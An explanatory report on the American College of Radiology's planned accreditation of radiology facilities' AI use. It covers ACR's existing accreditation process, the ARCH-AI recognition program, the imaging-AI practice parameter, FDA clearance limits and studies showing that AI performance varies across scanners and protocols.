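# The American College of Radiology's AI accreditation program for radiology facilities

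## What the American College of Radiology announced

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional society for radiologists in the United States, announced its AI Accreditation program on December 1, 2026, and plans to start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. ACR will accredit radiology facilities that peers judge to meet published standards for choosing artificial intelligence products, putting them into use, continuing to check them and deciding who is responsible for them. The accreditation applies to the facility, not to the products it uses.

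ACR is a nonprofit with more than 40,000 members, including radiologists, radiation oncologists (who treat cancer with radiation) and medical physicists. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), ACR will assess a facility's AI governance, security and privacy safeguards, technical integration of AI products, local acceptance testing, staff training and performance monitoring over time, among other areas. Each facility will also have to keep an inventory of the AI it has deployed.

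Governance means that identifiable people in the practice, usually a committee, have the authority to approve, restrict or remove a product. Security and privacy cover what happens to patients' images and records when a vendor's software processes them, often on computers outside the hospital. Technical integration means that the right scans reach the software and the results come back attached to the right patient while the radiologist is still reading. In local acceptance testing, the facility tries a product on its own cases before relying on it. Training would presumably have to include technologists and IT staff as well as physicians. Monitoring means measuring a product's performance for as long as it is in use, since a new scanner or a different mix of patients can degrade it.

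The inventory may be hard to compile, because AI can enter a department as a separate purchase, inside a new scanner or in an update to the reporting software, and there may be no one person who knows about all of it.

ACR is building the program on a practice parameter for imaging AI, a document of recommended practice that it wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and adopted in May 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many imaging programs as "software as a medical device", meaning software that performs a medical function without being part of a piece of hardware. ACR intends to cover these and also "certain AI applications" outside that category. The FDA does not treat software that only schedules appointments as a device, for example, but it is not yet clear which non-device applications ACR will include.

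As of early December 2026, ACR does not appear to have published the names of the pilot sites, how it will pick them, the scoring criteria, the fees, or who will be eligible once the pilot ends. It is also unclear whether reviewers will work from documents, visit in person or do both, and when the program will open to everyone. ACR's existing accreditations last three years, according to the trade publication The ICE Community, and the AI accreditation may well do the same, though this is a guess. ACR may not have decided some of these details yet. Tessa Cook, who chairs its Commission on Informatics, wrote in a 2026 column for members that a committee was still developing the accreditation, and a pilot is a natural way to find out which requirements are workable.

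### What a radiology facility does, and where AI comes in

A radiology facility makes and interprets medical images. It may be a department in a large hospital or a small outpatient center with one scanner. A physician orders the exam, a technologist positions the patient and runs the machine, and the images go into an archive called the PACS (picture archiving and communication system). A radiologist, a physician who specializes in medical images, then opens the exam from a worklist, studies it, compares it with older exams and dictates a report. The report goes back to the ordering physician and is usually the only part of the process that this physician acts on.

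AI can be used at nearly every one of these steps, and the products may not work together. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest CT that software has flagged for a nodule, a small spot in the lung. One AI tool writes its findings into the PACS, a second posts a risk score to its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. Each uses a different definition of "urgent". The radiologist has to reconcile all this while reading the scan.

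Most of these tools work in broadly similar ways. Developers train a neural network on many thousands of images, each with a label such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding", until it can score new images. The developer then sets a threshold, and the software reacts when a score passes it, though the reaction differs between tools.

Triage software reorders the radiologist's worklist. A program that looks for intracranial hemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) analyzes a head CT soon after the scan and moves the exam up the list if the score is high enough. The radiologist still reads every exam, so the direct effect of a missed bleed is that the patient waits in the ordinary queue. According to Cook, triage tools for hemorrhage, stroke and blood clots in the lungs were the first that radiologists adopted in their daily work.

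Detection software marks places in an image, such as spots on a mammogram that could be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether each is worth pursuing. Diagnosis software characterizes a finding, for instance by estimating how likely a lung nodule is to be malignant. Products often combine the two functions, but they fail differently, since detection software can miss a tumor and diagnosis software can rate one as harmless.

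Measurement software produces a number, such as an estimate of skeletal maturity from an X-ray of a child's hand or a grade of breast density from a mammogram. ACR tracks both uses in its national registry of AI performance. Many such tools first outline an organ or lesion pixel by pixel, a step called segmentation, and then calculate its size or volume. In a related use called opportunistic screening, software measures bone density, calcium in the arteries or fat in the liver on a scan that a physician ordered for another reason. The facility has to decide what to do with these unrequested measurements.

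The newest kind of AI tool drafts reports. Large language models can write the "impression", the short conclusion at the end of a report, from the findings a radiologist has dictated. Newer models that process images as well as text can produce an entire draft for the radiologist to correct. These tools are harder to check than a hemorrhage detector, which gives one right or wrong answer per scan. A draft may contain twenty statements, and an error in one can matter more than the other nineteen together.

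Cook begins the case for oversight by contrasting AI, which is "probabilistic, not deterministic", with a button in an electronic health record, which does the same thing every time. However, many image classifiers return the same score when given the same image twice, and variation from run to run occurs mostly in language models. A classifier's performance is hard to predict on images unlike those it learned from. Facilities face much the same practical problem with both kinds of software, since neither comes with a list of the cases it will get wrong.

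### How many products there are, and how many radiologists use them

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices that companies may legally market in the United States. The most recent count, from IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), is 1,524 entries, the latest dated March 30, 2026. The best figures for radiology's share come from RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI*, which counts 1,451 devices through December 2025, of which 1,104 (76%) were for radiology. If the two counts are comparable, the FDA added 73 devices in the first three months of 2026, almost the same as the 72 in the last quarter of 2025. Cook mentions a further update in June, so the total at the end of 2026 is presumably higher.

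Other sources give higher shares. Cook's column has both "nearly 80%" and "at least 80%". Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals* also gives nearly 80%, based on 1,039 radiology devices out of "over 1,300". The 76% is probably safer, because it is based on exact numbers for both radiology and the whole list. Whichever is right, no other specialty comes close. *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, a July 2026 article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covered a study of the FDA's records. The researchers found that growth had concentrated in specialties that depend on images, and that many busy areas of medicine had few devices.

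The list is an imperfect measure of what is on the market. The FDA compiles it largely by searching the public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms, so it can miss a product whose summary does not use those terms, and the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. Entries correspond to submissions, so a product can appear again when its maker returns to the FDA with a new version. The list also excludes AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device.

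It also does not measure use. The available figure on use comes from Cook, who reports that nearly 90% of ACR members who answered a survey said they used some form of AI in practice. Cook does not say when the survey was done or how many people responded, and radiologists who use AI may have been more likely to answer. "Some form of AI" could also mean anything from one dictation aid to a dozen detection tools. The figure is good evidence that AI has become ordinary in American radiology, but weak evidence about how much of the reading depends on it.

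### Clearance, accreditation, certification and recognition

A patient who sees that a hospital has "approved" or "certified" AI could reasonably take this to mean any of several things.

The FDA reviews the product and does not look at the particular hospital that later buys it. There are three routes to market. The most common is clearance, or 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest. The FDA includes devices from all three routes on its AI list. The agency said in a statement, quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, that the listed devices had met its premarket requirements, including a focused review of safety and effectiveness. That review also covers whether the studies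 included a suitable range of patients for the device's intended use, meaning the task, users and patients named in its labeling.

ACR accredits facilities. According to ACR's *The Gold Standard in Accreditation*, its older programs document that a facility meets requirements for equipment, staff and quality assurance. The process combines self-assessment with peer review. David Larson, a Stanford radiologist who has helped lead ACR's work on AI quality, explained the reasoning for AI accreditation in ACR's *The Practice of AI*. He expects the local practice and its health system to do most of the work of keeping AI safe, and accreditation to give the practice an outside check.

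Certification applies to a person. For example, the American Board of Radiology certifies radiologists who have completed their training and passed its exams. Certificates of training are only loosely related to certification. In September 2026 the Radiological Society of North America, a separate society, began offering one in AI. Imaging Technology News' *AI Certificate Program Being Offered by RSNA* (2026) describes it as on-demand training in evaluating, implementing and using imaging AI. The certificate shows that a radiologist has taken a course, but it does not replace board certification or show how the radiologist's employer runs its software.

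The ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI) program recognizes facilities based on their own attestation. When the ACR launched it, it asked facilities to work toward a set of good practices and attest that they complied (ACR, 2024). Attestation has some force because a facility has to read the requirements and put its name to them. Accreditation also requires someone outside the facility to examine the evidence.

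A hospital could have a cleared stroke detector, board-certified radiologists, an attestation of good practice and an accreditation from last year, and still have a problem. Suppose a technician changes a scanner setting in March and the detector stops receiving half of the scans. None of the four credentials would reveal this, so someone has to notice that the number of results has dropped.

### Four measures of accuracy

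Testing and monitoring both require a way to express how often a product is right. Four terms cover most of what is needed, and they are easiest to follow using the example of software that flags head CTs for bleeding.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with bleeding whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without bleeding whom it does not flag. If the developer lowers the threshold for a flag, the software will catch more bleeds but also raise more false alarms, so a high sensitivity means little without the specificity at the same threshold.

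Prevalence is the share of all scanned patients who have the condition. It describes the patients and has nothing to do with the software. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really do have bleeding, and it is what a radiologist experiences during a shift: when the alert appears, how often is it true? It depends on the other three:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

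The fraction is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, true and false. In a hypothetical example, two facilities each run a product with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 head CTs. The first is an emergency department where 10% of the patients have bleeding, and the second is an outpatient center where 1% do.

| | Emergency department | Outpatient center |
|---|---|---|
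| Patients with bleeding | 100 | 10 |
| Bleeds flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Bleeds missed | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | about 8% |

The same software is equally sensitive at both sites. Half of its alerts are correct in the emergency department, but only one in twelve is correct at the outpatient center, where radiologists may soon learn to ignore them. Accuracy, the share of all scans that the software gets right, would not show this difference, because it is 90% at both sites. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate at the outpatient center, at 99%.

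ACR's catalog of FDA-cleared imaging products now includes an error calculator based on this arithmetic. ACR says a practice can use it to predict how a commercial product will perform from how common the disease is among its patients. The formula above treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but both can change when the scanners or patients differ from those in the manufacturer's studies. A facility can only find out how much they change by testing the product on its own scans.

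## How ACR accreditation works and how it came to cover AI

ACR has accredited facilities since 1966. It began with radiation oncology and added mammography in 1987, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. CT followed in 2002, according to *Accreditation of Your CT Program* from Image Wisely, a radiation-safety campaign. ACR's *Impact Report 2025* gives a total of more than 38,000 "accredited entities", which appears to include individual scanners as well as practices. The CT program is a useful example to follow because many AI products analyze CT scans and facilities that apply for AI accreditation will probably have been through the CT process already.

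### The steps of CT accreditation

Before applying, a facility confirms that its staff meet ACR's requirements for experience and continuing education. These cover the physicians who interpret the scans, the supervising physician, the technologists and the medical physicist, who tests the scanner and measures its radiation dose. According to ACR's *CT Accreditation* page, facilities should also complete all the quality control tests that ACR and the scanner's manufacturer prescribe.

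The facility then submits an application, a fee and a signed agreement. ACR's *Clinical Image Testing* requires every scanner used for diagnostic exams to be tested, and the application must cover every type of exam the facility performs on it, such as chest, spine or cardiac exams. Otherwise a facility could leave out an old scanner that gives poor images.

Once ACR accepts the application, the facility has 45 days to send in a testing package for each scanner. ACR's *Testing Overview* divides the package into three parts: the medical physicist's annual evaluation of the scanner, images of a phantom, and images of patients.

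A phantom is a test object whose dimensions and materials ACR knows exactly, so reviewers can compare its image with what it should show. For example, an insert of a certain density should appear at a certain brightness, and reviewers can check whether fine bars at a known spacing are visible as separate bars. ACR may ask for up to four phantom scans with dose measurements, depending on how the facility uses the scanner.

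The facility submits images from two to seven patient exams for each scanner, with the protocol (the scanner settings and instructions) for each exam. The exams must come from real patients within six months of the date on the testing package, while phantom images can be up to 14 months old. ACR tells applicants to "choose examples of your best work", so the sample shows what the scanner and staff can achieve but is much weaker evidence of the quality of their routine exams.

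The reviewers judge image quality and do not assess diagnoses or comment on abnormal findings. ACR allows scans that show disease, provided the disease does not detract from the image quality. The program addresses the accuracy of interpretation less directly, by requiring a facility to show that it has a peer-review program, according to Image Wisely. This can be the facility's own or an outside one such as ACR's RADPEER, in which radiologists score each other's earlier readings.

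A scanner has to pass both the phantom test and the patient-image test. If it passes, according to ACR's *CT Accreditation Checklist*, ACR sends a three-year certificate and marketing materials and adds the facility to its public list. If it fails, the checklist gives the facility 15 days to decide whether to repeat the test, appeal or withdraw. The final report includes specific recommendations, and ACR expects the facility to fix the problem on its own after a scanner's first failure. ACR's *Options Following a Failure or Deficiency* also allows for a supplemental review or for reinstatement with corrective action.

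Many failures have little to do with scanner quality. Frequent deficiencies that ACR lists for CT include forms whose settings do not match those used to scan the phantom, and physicists' tests that used settings the facility does not use on patients. Some applicants leave out the dose images. AI accreditation could easily run into the same kind of error, for example if an inventory lists one version of a product but the hospital's server is running a newer one.

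ACR sends a renewal notice eight months before the certificate expires. The facility has 60 days to reapply and then goes through testing again with new images.

### What does not carry over to AI

A facility can apply for AI accreditation, pay a fee, document its staff's training and renew its certificate much as it does for CT, but the tests are harder to adapt from CT to AI.

ACR can use the same phantom for CT scanners from different manufacturers because the scanners all do the same job, but AI products do many different jobs. Testing a hemorrhage detector requires head CTs, testing a bone-age program requires X-rays of children's hands, and someone has to establish the correct answer for each case. ACR could assemble a standard set of cases for every common use, but those images would come from scanners elsewhere, whereas a phantom is scanned on the facility's own machine with its own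 settings. A product could therefore do well on the standard cases and still fail on local images. Developers might also get hold of the cases and tune their products to them.

Patient images have a different problem, which is that a few exams are not enough to measure an error rate. An experienced reviewer can often tell from one exam whether a CT image is too noisy or cuts off part of the anatomy. But suppose reviewers randomly picked seven head CTs with bleeding and ran them through software with a sensitivity of only 80%. The software would still flag all seven about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). If the facility could pick its best work, as CT applicants do, it would pass every time. A useful test of AI needs many more cases, chosen by a rule the facility cannot influence.

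It is also unclear what would be tested for AI in place of the individual scanner. ACR requires every CT scanner at a facility to be tested. If it applied the same rule to AI, a hospital with 12 products at five sites might have to submit up to 60 sets of results, and one weak product could hold up accreditation for the whole hospital. Reviewers could instead examine a sample of products, but they would have to choose the sample themselves.

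ACR certificates last three years, and ACR has a policy on changes in facilities, personnel and equipment between reviews. A new scanner is hard to miss, and a medical physicist evaluates each scanner every year. But a vendor can update AI software remotely several times during one certificate, and a later version may behave differently from the one the reviewers considered. ACR would have to decide which updates a facility must report and which require new evidence.

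This suggests that reviewers will mostly judge the facility's own tests and records, checking whether it tested a product on enough suitable cases and whether anyone acted on the results. ACR's radiation oncology accreditation program already works somewhat like this. According to ACR's *Accreditation Process for New and Renewing Radiation Oncology Facilities*, a radiation oncologist and a medical physicist study the application, visit the facility together to collect data, and submit the data for a report. A committee then uses the report to make a decision. A facility with deficiencies has 90 days to submit a corrective action plan. If ACR has deferred its decision, it may also require the facility to audit itself on measures the committee selects and send the results within six months, as ACR's *Options Following a Failure or Deficiency* for radiation oncology explains.

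A site visit would probably suit AI better than an uploaded package. A surveyor could pick a product from the inventory, ask to see its test results, and check which version is running. But visits cost more, and ACR would need enough people who know what to look for.

### ARCH-AI

Before accrediting facilities for AI, ACR launched ARCH-AI, a much lighter recognition program that relies on attestation, on June 26, 2024. It has seven criteria. According to ACR (2024), a facility needs an interdisciplinary AI governance group, an inventory of algorithms with detailed documentation, and security and compliance measures. It must also review and select algorithms carefully, document their uses and its training procedures, and monitor their safety and effectiveness. Finally, it must contribute to Assess-AI, ACR's national registry for comparing AI performance across sites.

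Facilities that complete the process receive a badge for their waiting rooms and lobbies. Christoph Wald, who chaired ACR's Commission on Informatics at the time, described ARCH-AI as "a low-cost, efficient system", and attestation should cost less than sending reviewers. The criteria overlap heavily with what ACR plans to assess for accreditation, so a facility that met them carefully has probably done much of the preparation.

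Participation has been modest. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, published some time after the registry's introduction in late 2024, reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined and that more than 50 other systems were in the pipeline. ACR's total for 2025 was 29 organizations, including the first site outside the United States, Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. If "organization" means roughly the same as "health system", most of the systems in the pipeline had not joined by then. ACR does not appear to have published a total for 2026.

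The article also gives a reason to treat recognition as weak evidence that a facility was already comparing its AI with other facilities'. Contributing to Assess-AI was one of the seven criteria, but only four health systems were fully live in the registry when 22 had joined ARCH-AI. Dozens more were still arranging contracts or getting connected. ACR's announcement refers to "working toward, and attesting to" compliance, so facilities could perhaps join with some of the work unfinished. This is a reasonable way to encourage good practice, since small facilities might never start if they had to have everything in place first.

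### The 2025 road map

In March 2025, *The Road Map for ACR Practice Accreditation for Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Larson, Bhargavan-Chatfield and colleagues, 2025) set out a plan to build a formal accreditation program on the experience from ARCH-AI. David Larson, a Stanford radiologist, chaired ACR's Commission on Quality and Safety at the time. Wald, one of the four co-authors, now chairs ACR's Board of Chancellors, so the plan has had support at the top of the organization.

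Radiology Business summarized the reasoning for accreditation as follows. AI products can perform differently in practice than in premarket tests, and accreditation has been one of radiology's main ways of managing quality for decades, but none existed for AI. This is a good argument for some kind of continuing check at the facility. Whether that check has to be accreditation is less clear, since ARCH-AI and a well-used registry might achieve some of the same result at lower cost. The case for accreditation depends largely on how many problems an outside reviewer would find that a facility had missed or been willing to overlook.

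Larson and colleagues also described three conditions that must be met before ACR creates an accreditation program for a technology. Enough practices must have adopted the technology to show what levels of performance, staff qualifications, equipment specifications and policies are appropriate. There must be enough qualified people to serve as peer reviewers. ACR must also have established the relevant practice parameters and technical standards.

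AI as a whole seems to meet the adoption condition, given how many of ACR's surveyed members use it, but some individual products may not. More than a thousand devices have been cleared for radiology, and some may have only a handful of customers, which gives ACR little basis for deciding how well those products should perform. Practices have more experience with running AI in general, such as how to organize a governance group or what tends to go wrong when a vendor installs an update. ACR may therefore be better placed to set standards for managing AI than for its accuracy.

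The supply of reviewers is harder to judge. Many radiologists read CT scans every day and can recognize a good one, but far fewer have tested an AI product on local cases or had to withdraw one. The organizations in ARCH-AI could probably supply enough reviewers with this experience for 10 pilot sites. A national program would need many more, and some of the best-qualified reviewers would work for organizations that are applying for accreditation.

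The remaining condition involves two kinds of document. According to ACR's *PP&TS Development and Revision Handbook* (PP&TS stands for "practice parameters and technical standards"), a technical standard covers what is quantitative or measurable and is meant to set a minimum level of performance. A practice parameter is looser. ACR now has a practice parameter for imaging AI, which refers to an older ACR technical standard for handling medical images electronically. ACR does not appear to have a technical standard that sets a minimum accuracy for AI. Ben Wandtke, who succeeded Larson as commission chair, told ACR in a 2026 interview that the next step was to go beyond monitoring and define "meaningful measures of performance". Without such measures, reviewers would have no equivalent of the phantom's pass mark.

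The hoped-for launch date for the accreditation was "approximately 2027", if ACR's Council approved it. The Council votes on ACR's policies, and its members include representatives of the state chapters.

### The practice parameter

Cook chaired the committee that wrote the parameter in 2025. According to ACR's *Resolution 13*, the text that went to the Council, the committee had 13 members, ten representing ACR and three representing the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). All 13 were physicians. A second committee of 40 people, including all 13 writers and several members with PhDs, then worked through the comments on the draft.

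The ACR bases its practice parameters on the current literature, expert opinion, comments from an open forum and "informal consensus". The AI parameter cites mostly guidelines, reviews and other ACR documents. None of its references appears to be a study of whether facilities that manage AI in the recommended way make fewer mistakes, which is the evidence that matters most for accreditation. This gap is understandable in a new field. Most of the recommendations are sensible precautions, but they are based mainly on the experience of the people who wrote them.

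An earlier ACR draft defined a "qualified end-user" (someone qualified to use an AI product and judge its output) as a licensed practitioner able to interpret medical images without AI. The Council's version requires a licensed physician. This change is consistent with ACR's long campaign against laws that would let other health professionals take over physicians' work. The Council's version also covers monitoring and AI for children in much more detail.

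The parameter covers AI that processes images in clinical work and that the FDA regulates as software as a medical device, including the detection, triage, diagnosis and measurement tools described earlier. It also covers AI that the FDA does not currently regulate in this way, such as some generative tools that work on images or text.

The parameter does not apply to 3D printing, for instance of anatomical models; AI designed only to manage business processes, such as billing or scheduling; or AI for acquiring or reconstructing images. The last exclusion has the largest practical effect. Reconstruction turns a scanner's raw measurements into a picture, and AI can do this from less data, which allows a faster MRI or a CT with less radiation.

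The draft drew this line differently, excluding AI that operates only on the scanner, such as MRI acceleration and CT reconstruction. It would therefore have excluded software that is built into a portable X-ray machine and flags a collapsed lung. The Council's version appears to cover that software, because it interprets the image and does not help to create it. This seems an improvement, since a false alarm has much the same effect whether it comes from the machine or a separate server.

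The Council's version distinguishes reconstruction from postprocessing, which enhances or alters an existing image. AI that removes noise during reconstruction is therefore outside the scope, while AI that removes noise from the finished image may be inside it, though a radiologist might not be able to tell the results apart. A hospital that switches to AI reconstruction also changes the images that its hemorrhage detector receives, and the parameter states that such changes can affect products used later in the process. The hospital would have to retest the detector even though the software that caused the change is outside the parameter's scope.

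ACR does not appear to have said whether the accreditation has the same exclusions as the parameter. Imaging Technology News says the program will cover "FDA-regulated imaging AI". Read literally, this could include AI reconstruction, because the FDA regulates scanners and the software inside them. The accreditation will most likely still follow the parameter, because ACR is building it on that document. If it does share the exclusions, a facility's certificate would cover only some of the AI it uses. ACR's CT program looks at the quality of a scanner's images, including phantom images, so it may catch some of the problems that poor reconstruction would cause.

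### The Council's vote and what is still undecided

The Council approved the parameter at ACR's annual meeting in Washington in May 2026. According to ACR, the Council considered 56 resolutions, adopted 52 and sent the other four back for more work. It approved 29 practice parameters and technical standards, four of them new. Since the Council sent back so few resolutions, most of the debate probably takes place earlier, while the committees are dealing with comments.

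ACR's practice parameters take effect on October 1 of the year the Council approves them, so this one had been in force for two months when ACR announced the accreditation. ACR normally reviews a parameter within five years but can do so sooner, and it says it will revise this one as the technology develops.

The Council also approved what Cook called "the exploration and development of AI accreditation". This let a committee start designing the program, but it may not count as approval of the finished version. In 2025, Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program* reported that ACR expected the Council to approve the accreditation in spring 2027. The next annual meeting runs from May 1 to 5, 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *American College of Radiology Announces Gold Medalists, Honorary Fellows for '27* (2026), and the pilot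 sites may have early results by then. A vote at that meeting would make sense, but ACR does not seem to have confirmed one since the Council's decision in May 2026. The Council may already have given all the approval the program needs.

The future of ARCH-AI is also unsettled. Larson and colleagues planned to retire it once the accreditation was in place. However, ACR has since extended it to other countries, and Wandtke named it among the existing programs when speaking of strengthening ACR's work on AI quality. ACR's *ARCH-AI* page still presents the program as active. This is consistent with the original plan, because the accreditation is not yet open to everyone and closing ARCH-AI now would leave most facilities with nothing to join. ACR could also keep it as a first step for facilities that are not ready for a full review. ACR does not appear to have announced a closing date or explained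 whether recognized facilities will get credit toward accreditation.

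## Why an FDA-cleared product still needs local checks

ACR's leaders justify accreditation partly by saying that AI can perform differently in practice than in premarket tests. How serious this problem is depends on what those tests cover and how much performance varies between hospitals.

### What the FDA examines

Most imaging AI reaches the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not make the new product less safe or effective or raise different questions about safety and effectiveness. The company submits test results to support this. For a hemorrhage detector, it might run the software on several hundred stored head CTs in which radiologists have already agreed whether there is a hemorrhage, then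 calculate the sensitivity and specificity. For some detection and diagnosis products, it must also show that radiologists read more accurately with the software than without it.

The review does catch problems. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the AI company Harrison.ai to let companies with an earlier clearance sell certain new detection, diagnosis and triage products without another review. The agency cited its own records, as Liz Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years it had put every submission under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a similar product on the market.

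FDA clearance allows a product to be sold nationwide, but a hospital's scanners or patients may differ from those in the test data. Clearing a device by comparing it with an earlier one, called the predicate, can also carry over the earlier device's weaknesses. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that the predicate may itself have had little clinical testing, and that about a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back through their predicates to devices that did not use AI.

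### How much evidence cleared products have

Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, read the public summaries for 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorized by June 2024. Companies had done some form of clinical testing on 208 of them (29%). They had tested 56 (8%) with a person using the software, and only 33 (5%) prospectively, meaning on new patients rather than stored scans. These figures are a little less alarming because the list includes many image-processing tools that may not need a full clinical study.

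Lin and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 691 AI devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. Only 24% of the summaries gave a sensitivity. The number of test sites appeared in 127 summaries (median four), and the sample size appeared in 323 (median 300).

Tests of that size can establish that a product works on average, but they are poor at finding differences between hospitals. For example, a company might test a detector on 300 scans, 75 from each of four hospitals. If about half show bleeding, each hospital contributes around 37 bleeds. Even if the true sensitivity is 90% everywhere, chance alone could put one hospital's result anywhere from about 80% to 100%, so a real drop of 10 points at one site could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

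A summary can leave out testing that the company did and the FDA saw, so these counts probably understate how much was done. However, a hospital choosing a product often has little other information. In a February 2026 letter to the FDA about the Harrison.ai petition, ACR (2026) called the 510(k) summaries the primary public source on a device's performance and limitations.

Published research supplies some of the missing evidence. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, which covers software that detects bleeding in the brain, found 32 studies of 13 products, with sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7%. About a fifth of the studies were prospective, and four other products had no published studies. The range comes from differences in products, patients and methods, so it does not measure how much any one product's performance varies between hospitals.

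Recalls can also reveal problems that premarket tests missed. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Recalls affected 60 devices (6%), and 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance. The low recall rate is partly reassuring, but a recall happens only after someone notices a fault and traces it to the product, so a detector that does badly at a few hospitals might never be recalled.

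### Updates that the FDA agrees to in advance

A product can also change after the FDA clears it. Companies retrain their models and adapt them to new equipment, and a full submission for each significant change would be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets a company make certain updates within limits agreed with the FDA beforehand.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the product. The company can then make those changes without a new marketing submission for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers labeling and when a change still needs a new submission.

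Suppose a company expects to retrain its hemorrhage detector for a new model of CT scanner. Its plan could state where the new images will come from, require at least 90% sensitivity with no loss of specificity on a fixed set of test cases, and describe how the company will notify users. If the new version passes, the company can release it. Adding skull fracture detection would fall outside the plan, and the company would probably have to go back to the FDA.

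Change control plans are sensible, since hospitals would otherwise wait longer for improvements. But the FDA approves the testing method in advance and does not review each version's results before release. A version that does better on the company's test cases could still do worse on one hospital's scans, so a hospital that has tested one version needs to know when the next arrives. Such updates may well become more common, because the FDA suggested these plans to companies as an alternative when it refused the petition.

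### Scanners

When a product does badly at a hospital, the cause can be hard to identify because several things usually differ at once. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a 2026 study of chest X-ray software in two countries, found that accuracy varied between centers. Possible causes included portable X-ray machines, image processing and the mix of patients, but because of the study's design, the researchers could not tell which were responsible.

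Some of the clearest evidence about scanners comes from mammography. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared three machines within one Swiss screening program by running a commercial product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 stored exams from six sites. The software scores each exam from 0 to 100. The researchers simulated flagging every exam with a score of 23 or more, the best single threshold for all three machines combined.

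| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Share flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |

Differences between the women do not seem to explain this. Radiologists had found more cancers per 1,000 exams on the Philips machines than on either of the others. The Philips scores were still about 10 points lower after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other factors. A company executive told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which is a plausible explanation. The sensitivity on Philips machines is uncertain because it is based on only 35 cancers, but the difference in how often exams were flagged is based on thousands of exams.

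A manager who looked only at false alarms would have concluded that the software worked best on the Philips machines. Lowering the threshold to 16 for those machines raised the sensitivity to 77.1%, still well below the 94.3% that the program's radiologists achieved on them without AI. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the product because the simulation had it decide alone, while its maker intends it to assist a radiologist.

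Google's mammography system needed a similar adjustment in the UK's National Health Service. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the system had higher sensitivity than the first radiologist to read the images when tested on 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services. When the researchers then ran it in the background on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, the distribution of the data had shifted and they had to recalibrate its threshold.

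A US hospital may not be free to make such adjustments itself. In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) think every hospital should validate a product locally, but they distinguish this from changing the product. Whether a hospital can change a threshold depends on the product's specifications and the hospital's own governance. Retraining the model will almost always require the vendor's involvement and a regulatory review.

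The same scanner can also start producing different images. Bibb Allen of ACR gave the example of an AI model that performs worse on images from a portable X-ray unit after the unit gets a software upgrade (reported in Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms*). The hospital might not think to check the AI, since only the X-ray unit's software changed.

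### Protocols, and scans that never reach the software

A scanner's protocol matters as well as its make. On CT, an injected dye called contrast brightens the arteries in the lungs, and a clot appears as a dark gap. When technologists scan for a suspected clot, they time the scan so that the contrast is in those arteries. For a routine scan of the chest and abdomen, they may wait longer, which can make a clot harder to see.

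In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026) studied a product from the company Aidoc in routine use at a large Dublin hospital. They looked at incidental clots, which turn up on scans ordered for another reason. During four months in 2023, the hospital performed 5,523 eligible scans, and radiologists reported clots on 35 of them. The software never analyzed 1,179 of the scans (21.3%).

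About half of the missing scans were CTs of the heart's arteries or of the arteries leading to the neck. Both include part of the lungs, but the hospital's system was not selecting and sending the right images. The software analyzed only 38% of the heart scans and 35% of the neck scans, compared with 97% of the scans for suspected clots. The hospital corrected the problem near the end of the four months, after contacting the vendor. The researchers could not determine why the software had not analyzed the rest of the missing scans.

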